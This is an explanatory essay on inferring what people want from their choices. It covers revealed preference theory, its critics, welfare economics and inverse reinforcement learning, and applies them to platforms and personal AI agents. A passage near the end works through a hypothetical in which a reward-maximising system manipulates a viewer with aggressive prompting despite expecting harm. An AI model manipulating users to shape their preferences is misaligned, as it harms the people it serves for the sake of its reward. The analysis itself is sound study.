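# Inferring preferences from observed behaviour: limits for institutions and personal AI agents

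## Choices, preferences and who infers one from the other

Preference inference means working out what people want from what they do. Companies, governments and, more recently, AI systems acting for individual users rely on it. Suppose a person watches short videos for two hours every night. The video service counts those hours as evidence that the viewer likes short videos and queues more, but the viewer tells a friend that they want to stop.

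The log is accurate and the viewer may well be sincere. To say whether the service has made a mistake, we have to distinguish choices, preferences and beliefs, which people confuse in everyday talk. A choice is an act, such as letting the next video play instead of closing the app. A preference is an attitude, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines as a subjective comparative evaluation. It belongs to somebody and ranks one thing against another. "Likes short videos" is therefore incomplete without the alternative. The viewer may prefer videos to staring at the ceiling and prefer sleep to both. Beliefs concern matters of fact, such as how long one more video will take.

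Welfare is how well someone's life goes for them, and philosophers disagree about what it consists in. Some say material conditions, some say happiness or a similar state of mind, and others say getting what one wishes for. Only the last view bases welfare on preferences, and its defenders usually exclude misinformed or self-defeating wishes. People also choose partly out of concern for others, loyalty to a tradition or moral conviction, so a notion of preference broad enough to explain all their choices is too broad to track their own welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this difficulty to the economist Amartya Sen. Fanciullo concludes in *On Sense and Preference* that the word "preference" has two senses, one closely connected to choice and the other to welfare.

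A stated preference is one that a person reports in words, whether in a survey, an instruction or a prompt, as the viewer does over breakfast. A revealed preference is one that an observer attributes to a person based on what they chose when other options were available, as the service does with the viewer. In *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, the psychologist Tom Stafford imagines a person who claims to love classical music but whose Spotify account shows 847 hours of Taylor Swift in a year. Economists have tended to trust the listening history over the claim, with some reason, since claims take little effort to make and people use them to look good. Stafford accepts this but thinks neither the claim nor the listening history settles what the person wants.

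### Samuelson's test

The economist Paul Samuelson introduced revealed preference in 1938 because he wanted a claim about prices and quantities that an observer could refute. In his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics*, Samuelson (1970) recalled that the theory of utility had been sinking into tautology. Economists held that people maximise their satisfaction, and when asked what satisfaction was, they replied that people would not have acted as they did unless the act maximised it. Samuelson first proposed defining preference by choice and dropping the mental state altogether. Most economists have not gone that far, but they still test claims about preference against observed prices and quantities.

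The weak axiom of revealed preference applies to choices between bundles. A bundle is a list of quantities, so (2,2) means two units of one good and two of another. Under the axiom, a consumer who chooses bundle x when a different bundle y is affordable must not choose y when x is affordable, so two shopping trips are enough to violate it.

| Prices of the two goods | Cost of (2,2) | Cost of (4,1) | Shopper buys |
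|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2) | 6 | 6 | (2,2) |
| (2,1) | 6 | 9 | (4,1) |

On the first trip, the shopper buys (2,2), although (4,1) costs the same. On the second, the shopper pays 9 for (4,1) when (2,2) would have cost 6.

On the first trip, (2,2) and (4,1) both cost 6. Samuelson stated the condition with strict inequalities, and the shopper satisfies that version because 6 is not less than 6. He also mentioned a variant that counts an equally expensive bundle as affordable, which the shopper violates. The variant is the right one to use as long as the shopper prefers more of both goods to less. With 9 to spend on the second trip, the shopper could have bought (3,3), which also costs 9 and contains more of both goods than (2,2). So (3,3) is better than (2,2), and (2,2) is at least as good as (4,1), yet the shopper bought (4,1). No single ranking of bundles accounts for both purchases. The shopper's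 tastes may have changed between the trips, or the shopper may have misread a label, but the violation shows only that the choices conflict, not why.

A shopper could also pass every pairwise comparison and still choose in a longer circle, taking x over y, y over z and z over x. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker proposed a strong axiom that rules out circles of any length. Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem, set out in Isaac's 2008 teaching notes, made this approach usable on real data. It shows that a finite record of purchases is free of circles, under a version of the axiom that allows for ties, exactly when the record fits some utility function on which a slightly different bundle could always make the consumer better off. Without that last condition, any record would fit a consumer who was indifferent between everything. The theorem lets an economist check a household's spending for consistency without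 guessing the form of its tastes.

The check cannot detect inconsistent preferences when a household's spending grows much faster than prices shift. The household could not have afforded its later purchases in the earlier period, so no reversal can appear.

Even where the check is strong, it tests only for consistency, and a person can consistently choose what is bad for them. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, give the extreme example of someone who, through a mental fault or an ill-suited rule of thumb, always picks the option that would score lowest on a perfect measure of happiness, if one existed. This person would pass the test, and an economist could write down the ranking that their choices maximise, but it would be the reverse of their real ranking. Aguiar, Hjertstrand and Serrano (2019), in *The Theory of Weak Revealed Preference*,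 raise the more ordinary concern that consumers can satisfy the weak axiom without maximising any utility function, in which case standard methods of inferring their welfare from their purchases may reveal little.

The nightly viewer would do well on a consistency test, since they make the same choice every evening for the same two hours. Their wish to stop does not count as a violation because no choice in the log reflects it.

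### What the transparent reading leaves out

The service's view of its viewer requires an assumption beyond the axiom. This is the transparent reading of behaviour, which means treating a choice as direct evidence of preference without separately accounting for beliefs, habits, pressure or available options. Rubinstein and Salant describe a similar approach as standard in economics, where the modeller assumes that the ranking implicit in a person's choices is identical to the ranking in their mind.

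The most general omission in inferring preferences from choices is the chooser's beliefs. Someone may pick one of two sweets simply because they like it, but a school-leaver who picks a degree course is acting on expectations about where it leads. If those expectations are false, they may pick the course that serves their aims worst. The options themselves can also change what someone believes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a guest stays for tea when the alternative is going home, but goes home when the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The guest likes tea as much as before but has learned something about the friend.

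A chooser may also see the options differently from the observer. In an example from Rubinstein and Salant, someone receives two candidates' files, stacked in alphabetical order, and takes the top one without reading either. An observer who thinks of the files by their contents, and assumes the chooser does too, concludes that the chooser thinks candidate A is better. Online shoppers also pick from lists that someone else has arranged, so an observer would need to record the order of the list too.

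Choices reveal preferences only among the options available. In a joke Stafford retells, an economist and a friend walk past a sports-car dealership. The friend says they would really like one of the cars, and the economist replies, "No you wouldn't," because the friend has not bought one. In an example from Tom Slee's book *No One Makes You Shop at Wal-Mart* (2006), a walker falls down a well in remote country, and a companion offers to lower a rope for $1,000,000. A walker who pays reveals a preference for paying over dying, but an observer would be wrong to infer that they were content with the price.

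An option can disappear from a market without anyone behaving badly. George Akerlof showed this in 1970 using the market for used cars, an example that Slee and then Stafford retell with round numbers. A sound car is worth $14,000 to both buyers and sellers and a defective one $10,000, but only the seller knows which kind a car is. A buyer who thinks the two are equally likely offers $12,000. No owner of a sound car will accept that, so only defective cars are left, and the buyer, realizing this, pays $10,000 for one. Sales records would show steady demand for defective cars, even though the buyer wanted a sound one and would have paid its full price.

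Impulse is the omission that matters most for viewers of short videos. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that sincerely aims to make its users happy, when their choices in the moment conflict with what they want. The platform sees only engagement, which is measured use such as clicks, time spent and return visits. In the model, some changes to the content raise engagement and make users happier, while others raise engagement but make them less happy, so even a well-meaning platform cannot tell from higher engagement alone whether a change was good for users.

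Social pressure can hide a steady preference. Erna, another of the encyclopedia's characters, is a dinner guest who would like the apple in the fruit bowl but takes nothing because it is the last piece of fruit. If there had also been an orange, she would have taken the apple. Her choices fail the consistency test, and an observer might think she is confused, but she is only following the polite rule of not taking the last piece.

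Strategic behaviour, in which people choose based on what they expect others to do, can also hide preferences. Suppose two friends would most like to meet at a quiet café, would next prefer to meet at a noisy one, and would least like to miss each other. Each expects the other to go to the noisy café, so both go there every week. An observer can learn that they would rather meet than not, but not that they prefer the quiet café, because neither friend can choose where both of them go. Rubinstein and Salant use a game of this form to argue that even the modest judgement that both players would be better off with another outcome requires information that choices do not supply. Viewers of a video service can also act strategically, by skipping a video they would enjoy to avoid being shown many more like it.

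An observer can fill some of these gaps by collecting more information, such as the order of a list or what people expected. A more mathematical dispute is whether choices alone could ever identify a single set of preferences.

### Who does the inferring

An institution is an organisation or rule-governed system that decides for many people, such as a company, a market, a regulator or a welfare office. It knows few of those people personally and has to act on signals it can count. A supermarket restocks what sold last week. A welfare office may assume that people who don't claim a benefit don't want it. AI laboratories show people two answers from a model and train the model towards the kind that people pick. Online platforms have the richest records, since they can run experiments on their users continuously, and Kleinberg and colleagues observe that platforms rely throughout on a revealed-preference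 assumption when they model users. An institution need not be cynical to rely on behaviour, which is easy to collect, comes in the same form for everyone, and is harder to fake than a survey answer. But it doesn't hear what people say about their choices in private conversation.

A personal agent is an AI system that searches, chooses, negotiates or buys on behalf of one user. *Your agent, whose interests?* (Azhar, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Pattie Maes, who in 1994 described a software assistant that gains its competence by learning from its user "as well as from agents assisting other users". Such agents are now on general sale. OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, in September 2026, and they can schedule meetings and make travel arrangements, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent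 that works across a person's everyday apps, learns from conversations and reflects on what matters to that person.

Such an agent can learn a user's preferences in several ways. The user can state them, or the agent can infer them from past conversations, as the memory feature in OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT is meant to do. When the feature appeared in April 2024, users could ask the system to save particular facts. OpenAI now says ChatGPT uses memory to learn a user's "preferences, projects, and constraints". In an OpenAI example reported by The Decoder, ChatGPT uses its memory of a user's liking for wildlife photography and quiet restaurants to plan a trip around both. Users can open a summary of what the system has stored and correct an entry, which few people can do with the profile a shop or a video service keeps on them.

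A personal agent does differ from an institution, but less than it seems to. If the agent infers from a string of bookings that its user likes quiet restaurants, that is still a revealed preference, and the bookings might reflect a companion's poor hearing. Maes's assistant was already learning partly from other people's agents, so it pooled information across people to some extent, as institutions do. An agent can also start from a record that a platform has compiled. Meta has put Muse into Instagram's direct messages, where, according to TechRadar's *Meta's Muse just slipped into some Instagram users DMs*, it draws on the user's activity to help with travel plans and the week's meals. An agent that knew the nightly viewer only through two hours of video a night would have the same evidence as the video service and good reason to reach the same conclusion. If it had also heard the remark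 over breakfast, it would have to decide whether to act on the remark or the viewing record when the viewer asks for another video at eleven in the evening.

Hopes for these systems are still high. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, looks forward to agents as "our faithful representatives, continuously aligning to our preferences". Whether that hope is sound depends on whether the transparent reading of behaviour misleads the institutions that rely on it and, where it does, whether having a personal agent make the inference instead fixes the problem.

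## The case for relying on what people choose

Advice to trust people's choices over their words can be a claim about meaning, evidence or policy. The claim about meaning is that an economist who says someone prefers tea to coffee means only that the person picks tea when they could have coffee. The claim about evidence is that a preference is a state of mind, and choices are the best available sign of it. The claim about policy is that institutions should aim to give people what they choose.

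These claims have different implications for the nightly viewer who wants to stop. If preferring just means picking, the viewer prefers videos to sleep, and the remark over breakfast is irrelevant. If choices are the best evidence of preference, the remark and the viewing log are both evidence about the viewer's mind, but the log deserves more weight. If institutions should satisfy choices, the service should keep supplying videos. The claims about meaning and evidence cannot both be true for the same sense of "preference", because if a preference is only a pattern of choice, the choices are the preference itself rather than evidence of it.

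### Preference as a pattern of choice

The best-known recent defence of the claim about meaning is *The Case for Mindless Economics*, by the Princeton economists Gul and Pesendorfer (2005). They were replying to neuroeconomists, who study the brain to explain economic decisions and had used brain data to reject standard economic models. They argued that brain data cannot contradict a standard model, because the model describes how people's choices change with their incentives and includes nothing about how the brain makes those choices. They added that economists' data consist of choices, and that the standard approach has no method for using other data to measure preferences. In their view, economists may take hypotheses from psychology but can test them only against choices.

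A reviewer at Econlib (2006) accepted Gul and Pesendorfer's logic, comparing it to saying that a study of the common cat cannot disprove a theorem about prime numbers. But the reviewer complained that they came close to separating economics from the mind by definition. In *How mindless is standard economics really?*, Schipper objects that economists already use evidence other than choices, and have to, because standard theory has content that no choice procedure could reveal.

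The philosopher Johanna Thoma (2021) defends the same claim in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, without relying on a division between disciplines. Many philosophers regard decision theory as a refined version of everyday explanation, in which someone drinks from a mug because they want coffee and believe the mug contains it. On their view, a preference has to be a mental state, or it could not explain anything. She argues that even people who want such explanations should define preferences by choices.

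A consistent preference ranking has to describe options in great detail. Suppose someone drinks coffee most mornings, but not when they are running late or when it would leave none for their flatmate. A ranking of this person's options needs one entry for coffee on a morning when they have time and the pot is full, and another for every circumstance that would change the choice. Hardly anyone has attitudes towards options described in such detail. Thoma concludes that economists who treat the ranking as a mental state attribute to people thoughts they often don't have. If economists instead treat it as a summary of choices, they can still use it as a clue to the broader desires behind those choices, such as liking coffee and caring about the flatmate.

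Leaving motives out also lets the theory cover more cases. People choose from habit, on impulse, out of obligation or after long deliberation, and psychologists disagree about the details. An economist who defines preferences by choices can describe them all with the same mathematics, which researchers have also applied to rats and pigeons. The choosers only have to respond consistently to what they believe or register about their options.

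That condition reintroduces belief. Critics such as Daniel Hausman argue that nobody can infer a preference from a choice without knowing what the chooser believed. *In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) concedes that economists have to describe the options as the chooser understands them, but argues that they need not say what motivated the choice. For the person who took the top file without reading it, the economist should record a choice of the top file, not of candidate A.

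With this concession, the definition still holds, but preferences can't be read directly from behaviour without considering beliefs. A viewer who thinks each video will be the last chooses "one more, then bed" forty times in an evening without ever choosing to watch two hours of videos. A service that has data only on the total viewing time has not described the options well enough to record a preference in Thoma's sense.

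Defining "prefers" as "picks" also gives no reason, by itself, to think that people benefit from getting what they pick, though they may. The definition leaves out information that would help settle the question, such as whether a choice came from a craving or a considered plan. Gul and Pesendorfer oppose using happiness or brain activity as a new standard of welfare, but their argument about method shows at most that such standards fall outside economics as they conceive it. A video service that only wants to forecast tomorrow's viewing can adopt their definition and lose nothing, but it needs another argument to claim that its viewers are better off.

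### Choices as evidence of what people want

The usual reason for trusting choices over words is that choosing means giving something up. Stafford gives the examples of people who say they would pay more for healthy food but order the cheap burger, and people who say they want independent bookshops in town but buy their books online until the shops close. Answering a survey requires no such sacrifice, so someone who cares slightly about healthy food can give the same answer as someone who cares a great deal. But the healthier meal costs more, and a customer who can afford either will pay extra only if the difference is worth it to them. Buying it is therefore better evidence of a strong preference than ticking "yes" on a form. People are also less likely to spend extra money than to adjust a survey answer just to make a good impression on a researcher.

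This argument is stronger when people give up more to make a choice. Someone who buys a house gives up years of income, while someone who lets the next video start gives up a minute or two and doesn't have to do anything. Much of the behaviour that online services record takes nearly as little sacrifice as talking, and the more serious consequences, such as lost sleep, come later. The bookshop example has a different weakness. A customer who orders online may sincerely want the shop to survive and also know that one purchase will not save it.

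People also know much that they never put into words, which is another reason to watch what they do. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued against central planning on the ground that no planner could gather the knowledge it requires. A committee of experts may be able to hold scientific knowledge, but planning also requires knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which steamers would otherwise sail half empty, an estate agent knows of a passing opportunity, and someone in a factory knows that a machine is idle. Statistics lump together items that differ in location or quality, and those differences may be what matters for the decision. Hayek also thought that only individuals know how important their various ends are to them. He therefore argued that decisions should be left to the "man on the spot".

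That person still needs some information about conditions elsewhere, and Hayek thought prices supplied it. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it, without needing to know whether a source has disappeared or somebody has found a new use for it.

Hayek was writing about resources more than tastes, but later writers have applied his argument to tastes as well. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, describes this local knowledge as tacit and holds that people reveal it only through their actions and choices in a market. He cites the urban planner Alain Bertaud's remark that planners cannot know why a household picks a particular location, and proposes that personal agents bargain on their users' behalf.

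Hayek's argument is mainly about who should decide, and it supports leaving decisions with people more than collecting their choices and inferring what they want. A manufacturer can respond to the price of tin without anyone working out what other manufacturers prefer. A platform that gathers millions of clicks and decides what each person sees next is more like the planner, because it has to group people and situations that look alike in its records. A personal agent is closer to its user's circumstances. It may have information that the user has a bad back and avoids long flights, but the user will still know things they have never told the agent or revealed in a recorded choice.

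Whether choices are better evidence than words is therefore an empirical question, and the answer may differ between houses and videos. It also depends on what the observer is trying to learn. Past choices have an obvious advantage in predicting the next choice under similar conditions, but a person's own account could better predict which choices they will regret. Researchers have begun to compare how well AI systems do with people's choices and with their written prompts. Even if choices turn out to be better evidence of a state of mind, statements can still be evidence too, so an observer who has both the viewing log and the breakfast remark should use both.

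### Satisfying choices as the aim of policy

An institution that overrides someone's choice substitutes its own judgement of what is good for that person. Many welfare economists, who assess policies by their effects on individuals, try to avoid this by deferring to people's own views of their interests. Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, calls this the anti-paternalist ideal and finds several grounds for it. One is that people's own attitudes settle what is good for them, or are at least the best evidence of it. Another is that respect for autonomy requires deference even when people are mistaken about their own good. The economist Robert Sugden starts from the social contract tradition, in which rules have to be justifiable to every citizen. He thinks economists should show each citizen that a proposal is in that citizen's interests,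 rather than address recommendations to a policymaker.

Another reason to defer to people's choices is that outsiders may know little about their interests. In an earlier draft, Thoma (2020) credits economists who derive preferences from observed choices with epistemic humility about other people's interests. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues for a working presumption in favour of people's own judgements, provided that those judgements are informed and free of behavioural bias. He adds that the presumption could be stronger if those who want to interfere might be self-interested or malevolent. This concern is fairly strong for companies, which usually have money at stake in what their customers do.

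Deference is harder when a person's choices conflict. Where a cafeteria places its food can affect what customers take, though few of them care about the placement itself. If a customer takes either chocolate or a banana depending on which is at eye level, there is no single choice to defer to. Behavioural economists often treat some choices as mistakes and reconstruct what the customer would have chosen by reasoning correctly. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Sugden object, in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, that this method assumes a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Defenders of choice can extend the objection to any critic who wants to satisfy people's true preferences instead of their choices, because that critic has to decide which choices reveal the true preferences.

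Thoma explains why that decision is hard to make without paternalism. If the reconstructed preferences are supposed to be actual states of mind, then everyone who chooses inconsistently is acting against their own better judgement, which is implausible as a general account. If they are what the person would want under ideal conditions, they may have little to do with what the person wants now. Someone who already had all publicly available information might have no desire left to read, but an economist can't infer from this whether an ordinary person who lacks that information has an interest in reading. There may also be no preference to reconstruct, since a customer who wants snacks to be cheap, healthy and tasty may have no settled way of trading these off.

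The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel try to minimise the outsider's discretion. Bernheim describes their method as defining welfare directly in terms of choice, without unverifiable assumptions about people's underlying objectives. The economist first discards choices that are clearly mistakes, as when a vegetarian with a sweet tooth passes over a mince pie without knowing that it contains no meat. A choice counts as a mistake only if the chooser misread the options in a way that conflicts with information available to them, and would otherwise have chosen differently. The economist then ranks one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. A customer who never takes liquorice, wherever it sits, is better off with one of the other snacks. The economist leaves chocolate and bananas unranked for the customer who switches between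 them.

Thoma defends defining preferences by choices, but on grounds that weaken the original claim about policy. Thoma thinks that what ultimately matters is people's underlying desires, such as those for taste, health and low cost, rather than the preferences defined by their choices. On this account, a choice is an attempt to serve those desires, and it can go wrong. An institution may then correct someone's choice of means if it has good evidence of a mistake and knows how to fix it, though the burden of proof should be high.

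Sugden avoids having to decide which choices count by ranking only the sets of options that people have. Under Sugden's Opportunity Criterion, a person's welfare increases whenever they gain options without losing any. However, the criterion cannot compare two sets when each contains an option the other lacks, so it cannot rank the many policies that remove some options while adding others.

An institution that claims only to follow behaviour must also decide which choices count. Suppose that at lunchtime the nightly viewer sets a one-hour limit on the video app, then dismisses it at eleven in the evening. Both are choices, and a service that counts only the second has decided which one matters. On Bernheim and Rangel's method, neither stopping nor continuing is unambiguously better for the viewer unless someone can show that one of the choices was a mistake. Sugden's criterion would favour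 offering the limit, since viewers who do not want it can leave it off. The anti-paternalist argument is a good reason not to lock the viewer out at midnight, but it does not support starting the next video unasked.

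## The case that choices do not identify preferences

Erna, the polite dinner guest, fails the consistency test although her tastes never change. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, described a similar guest, who leaves the last apple in a basket but takes one when there are two. He argued that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. Samuelson had wanted a test that an observer could run on behaviour alone. If Sen is right, the observer can't interpret the result without knowing something about what the guest is trying to do.

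An economist could remove the conflict by treating "the last apple" and "one of two apples" as different options. But *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) points out that if the description of each option includes every feature of the situation, each option is available in only one situation. Nothing the economist learns from one choice would then apply to another.

Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, leave the options as they are and list separately which ones a norm forbids in each situation. A choice counts as rational if the chosen option is at least as good as every other option the norm permits. Once the norm "don't take the last apple" is included, the guest's choices fit a steady preference for apples over nothing. The method can handle any norm, but the economist has to supply the norm. An economist who could invent norms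 freely might declare that everything the guest left in the basket was forbidden, and the choices would then fit any ranking.

Economists call this an identification problem. Data identify someone's preferences when one set of preferences fits the data better than any other.

### Choices and beliefs

As Hausman argues, an observer also needs to know what the chooser believes. He defines a preference as a person's ranking of options in light of everything they think bears on the options' value, so the same preference can lead to different choices when beliefs differ. The nightly viewer's log would look the same whether they prefer videos to sleep or prefer sleep but expect to lie awake if they put the phone down.

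An observer can't work out the viewer's beliefs or preferences from the log alone, but could use the log to work out either one if they knew the other. Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, propose using bets to find out the beliefs first. Suppose someone has just seen a fair coin land heads six times. They can choose a bet that pays $1 with probability 0.45 if the next flip is tails, or one that pays $1 with probability 0.55 if it is heads. If they choose tails, they must think tails has more than a 55% chance, provided they want the dollar and don't care how the coin lands. They have fallen for the gambler's fallacy, the idea that tails is "due".

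Knowing about the mistake helps the observer learn the person's tastes. Suppose that after six heads, the person asks for blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads, and that after six tails they ask for the reverse. They attach blueberries to whichever side they think is more likely, so they presumably like blueberries more. An observer who assumed that the person made no mistakes would have to suppose that their taste in berries depends on the coin, and could not tell which berry they prefer.

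Hausman's point therefore doesn't rule out inferring preferences, as long as the observer can find out what the chooser believes. Inferring beliefs from bets also assumes that people pick the bet they think is more likely to pay. A more general problem arises if the observer doesn't know how the person turns preferences into actions.

### One pattern of behaviour, opposite preferences

AI researchers study this problem under the name of inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system observes someone's behaviour and tries to infer their reward function, a numerical score for each action in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the product of two hidden things. One is the reward function, R. The other is what they call a planner, p, which is the person's whole way of turning rewards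 into actions, including every bias and lapse. Putting R into p gives the person's policy, π, which specifies what they do in every situation:

p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that an observer trying to find a person's reward function R already knows their policy π, which is exactly what the person would do in every possible situation. Further observation of behaviour therefore could not add anything. Even then, every reward function fits π, because for any R there is a planner that ignores rewards and always produces π.

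The same behaviour also fits the opposite reward function. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative. If p picks the action with the highest score, −p picks the one with the lowest. The two minus signs cancel in (−p)(−R) = p(R), so a perfectly rational person with one set of preferences behaves exactly like a perfectly anti-rational person with the opposite set.

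Each row below gives one explanation of why a viewer would set a one-hour limit at lunchtime and then dismiss it at eleven in the evening.

| What the viewer values | How the viewer decides | What would help the viewer |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the limit at lunchtime and dismissing it at eleven | Picks the act they value most | Offering a limit that is easy to dismiss |
| Leaving the limit off at lunchtime and stopping at eleven | Picks the act they value least | Removing the limit and closing the app at eleven |
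| Nothing | Follows a fixed routine | Nothing makes a difference |
| Being rested in the morning | Plans well at lunchtime and gives in to impulse at eleven | Making the limit hard to dismiss |

Most people would pick the last row, but that row also has an opposite, in which the viewer wants to be tired in the morning, acts against that wish at lunchtime and gives in to impulse at eleven.

Which row is true makes no difference to forecasting what the viewer will watch, since all the rows predict the same behaviour, but it matters to anyone who wants to help the viewer. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the possible harm as regret, the gap between the best total score the person could have had and the score they get. Using a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, they show that whatever an AI system does, there is a reward function for which its regret is at least half the worst regret possible.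 The system can't rule out that reward function, because every reward function fits the behaviour.

Researchers already knew of two milder ambiguities. The first is that an observer can't tell someone's scores for the options from the same scores doubled or raised by ten, which is harmless because the ranking stays the same. The second comes from watching someone in too few environments. If videos always start automatically, an observer can't tell whether the viewer enjoys the next one or just dislikes reaching for the phone, but could find out by making the viewer tap to continue. In 2016 Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed that observing optimal behaviour across enough different environments resolves this second ambiguity. The unknown planner remains a problem even then, because a planner can be irrational in every environment.

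The problem also remains if the observer listens as well as watches. Speech is behaviour, so a full description of the viewer's behaviour already includes the remark over breakfast about wanting to stop. A planner that reverses the viewer's preferences would make them say the opposite of what they want. The remark is evidence of a wish to stop only if the listener assumes that people usually mean what they say.

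### Why simplicity does not help

The usual scientific preference for the simpler of two theories that fit the data does not rule out the anti-rational viewer, absurd as that viewer seems. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward together as the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. Reversing both takes only a few more symbols, so the true pair and its opposite are about equally simple.

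The simplest pairs of planner and reward are also useless. Any pair must reproduce the person's behaviour, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than a program for the behaviour itself. The first three rows of the table come close to that minimum because each takes the viewer's behaviour as given and adds a short instruction, such as "score whatever this person does as 1 and everything else as 0".

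The last row needs more detail, such as when impulse takes over and how strong it is, and a realistic planner would also have to include hundreds of other biases. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, so the planner would have to include its size for each product and each person.

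Armstrong and Mindermann prove only one part of this argument, that reversed and degenerate pairs are simple in a reasonable programming language. The language must be reasonable because someone could design one in which the true pair is a single digit. The other part, that the realistic pair is much more complex, is a conjecture because nobody can write that pair down. But the proof about reversed pairs is enough to show that we can't use simplicity to determine whether a person wants something or its opposite. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve this problem.

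Looking inside the decision-maker might identify preferences when choices do not. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with a very strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Her opponent, Bob, has been playing very confidently, and Alice stays in the hand. She may want the money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and think, from his confidence, that he has the unlikely pair. These opposite motives lead to the same act. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. This is a reason to doubt that economists can ignore everything but choices, as Gul and Pesendorfer recommend, at least if they want to know what people value. But we would still have to know that a variable labelled "chance of winning"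 really represents that, and the parts of a human brain have no labels.

The problem gets worse when the observer can also influence behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and, when they buy the products, concludes that they like the products. An equally good explanation is that the advertisements led people to act against their unchanged tastes.

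A system that assigns some probability to both explanations may still have an incentive to manipulate the viewer. Suppose it assigns a 90% probability to the viewer's tastes never changing, and a 10% probability to the viewer truly loving whatever the prompts promote after a few weeks of aggressive prompting. Leaving the viewer alone is worth 10 points in either case. Prompting is worth 5 points if tastes never change and 100 if they do, so its expected value is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 14.5. A system that maximises expected reward would start prompting, even though it assigns a 90% probability to this making the viewer worse off.

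### Models of human error

Researchers have tried to get around the problem by assuming something about how people decide. The most common assumption in machine learning is that people are roughly rational but make random errors. According to Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, the usual version is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a choice c rises with its expected utility U(c):

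P(c) ∝ exp(β × U(c))

The number β measures how rational the person is. When β is zero, they choose at random, and as it grows they come closer to always choosing the best option.

Suppose the viewer keeps watching on 95 nights out of 100. The odds are 19 to 1, and ln 19 is about 2.9, so the model implies that β × (U(watch) − U(stop)) is about 2.9. If β is 1, watching is worth 2.9 units more than stopping. When β is positive, the 5 nights on which the viewer stopped count as errors, and the model cannot represent someone who makes the same mistake on the other 95. If β were −1, the same data would imply that stopping is worth 2.9 units more than watching. Researchers sensibly assume that β is positive, but they can't establish this from the data.

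Since people's mistakes tend to follow patterns, a better model would include known biases. Owain Evans and colleagues have built systems that infer a person's preferences together with specific biases, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards. Such a model could attribute the limit the viewer set at lunchtime to a preference for sleep, and the choice to dismiss it at eleven to bias.

The same approach can guide decisions on someone's behalf. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* describes a proposal by Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker for a doctor treating an unconscious patient who once answered a survey about medical risks. If the answers conflict, an analyst fits a psychological model that allows for loss aversion and distorted probabilities, then removes both from the model and uses what remains to choose a treatment. This assumes that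 the psychological model is accurate and that expected utility theory, in which people weight each outcome by its probability, is the right standard for the patient. If the patient cares more about avoiding losses than about making equal gains, the analyst treats this as an error and corrects it.

A list of biases may also omit an important one. In 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues suggested learning people's biases from data alongside their preferences, which would avoid the need for a complete list. But as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe, a system that puts no limits on what errors people might make faces Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again. It has to start with some assumptions about human error. Armstrong and Mindermann thought one such method promising, in which the system first assumes that people are rational apart from random errors, then adjusts this assumption to fit their behaviour.

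Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour starting instead from resource rationality, the idea that people make sensible use of limited time, attention and computing power, and that many biases result from this. This assumption would exclude the anti-rational viewer, because finding the worst option takes as much thought as finding the best. It would not exclude every rival explanation, and it could mislead if some habits have causes other than saving effort. Later research has therefore made the problem more manageable by adding assumptions, but has not shown how to do without them.

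### Setting aside suspect choices

Bernheim and Rangel's method leaves options unranked when choices conflict. It attributes no reward function to anyone, so it can be used without deciding whether the viewer wants sleep or the opposite. It does require distinguishing the options from the conditions in which people choose them, such as the time of day or the order of a list. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if someone else made the choice. A car's colour would stay the same, so it belongs to the option. The hour at which the viewer decides is a condition of choice.

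The economist can fill some of the gaps in the ranking by discarding mistaken choices, such as those caused by failures of attention, memory or forecasting. American visitors to Britain sometimes step in front of cars because they look only to the left, but nobody concludes that they wanted to be hit. In earlier work on addiction, Bernheim and Rangel cited neuroscientific evidence that repeated drug use disrupts the brain's forecasts of reward when the user encounters cues associated with the drug. They therefore recommended relying on choices made away from those cues, such as advance commitments.

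Comparable evidence about autoplay would justify ignoring what the viewer does at eleven and relying on the lunchtime limit. Without it, both choices count. Some people would trust the lunchtime choice because the viewer makes it at a distance from temptation, while others would trust the later one because the viewer can feel what another video is worth only at that moment. Bernheim and Rangel say that choices alone cannot settle this. Asking the viewer at lunchtime which choice should count wouldn't help, since the answer would be another choice made at a distance.

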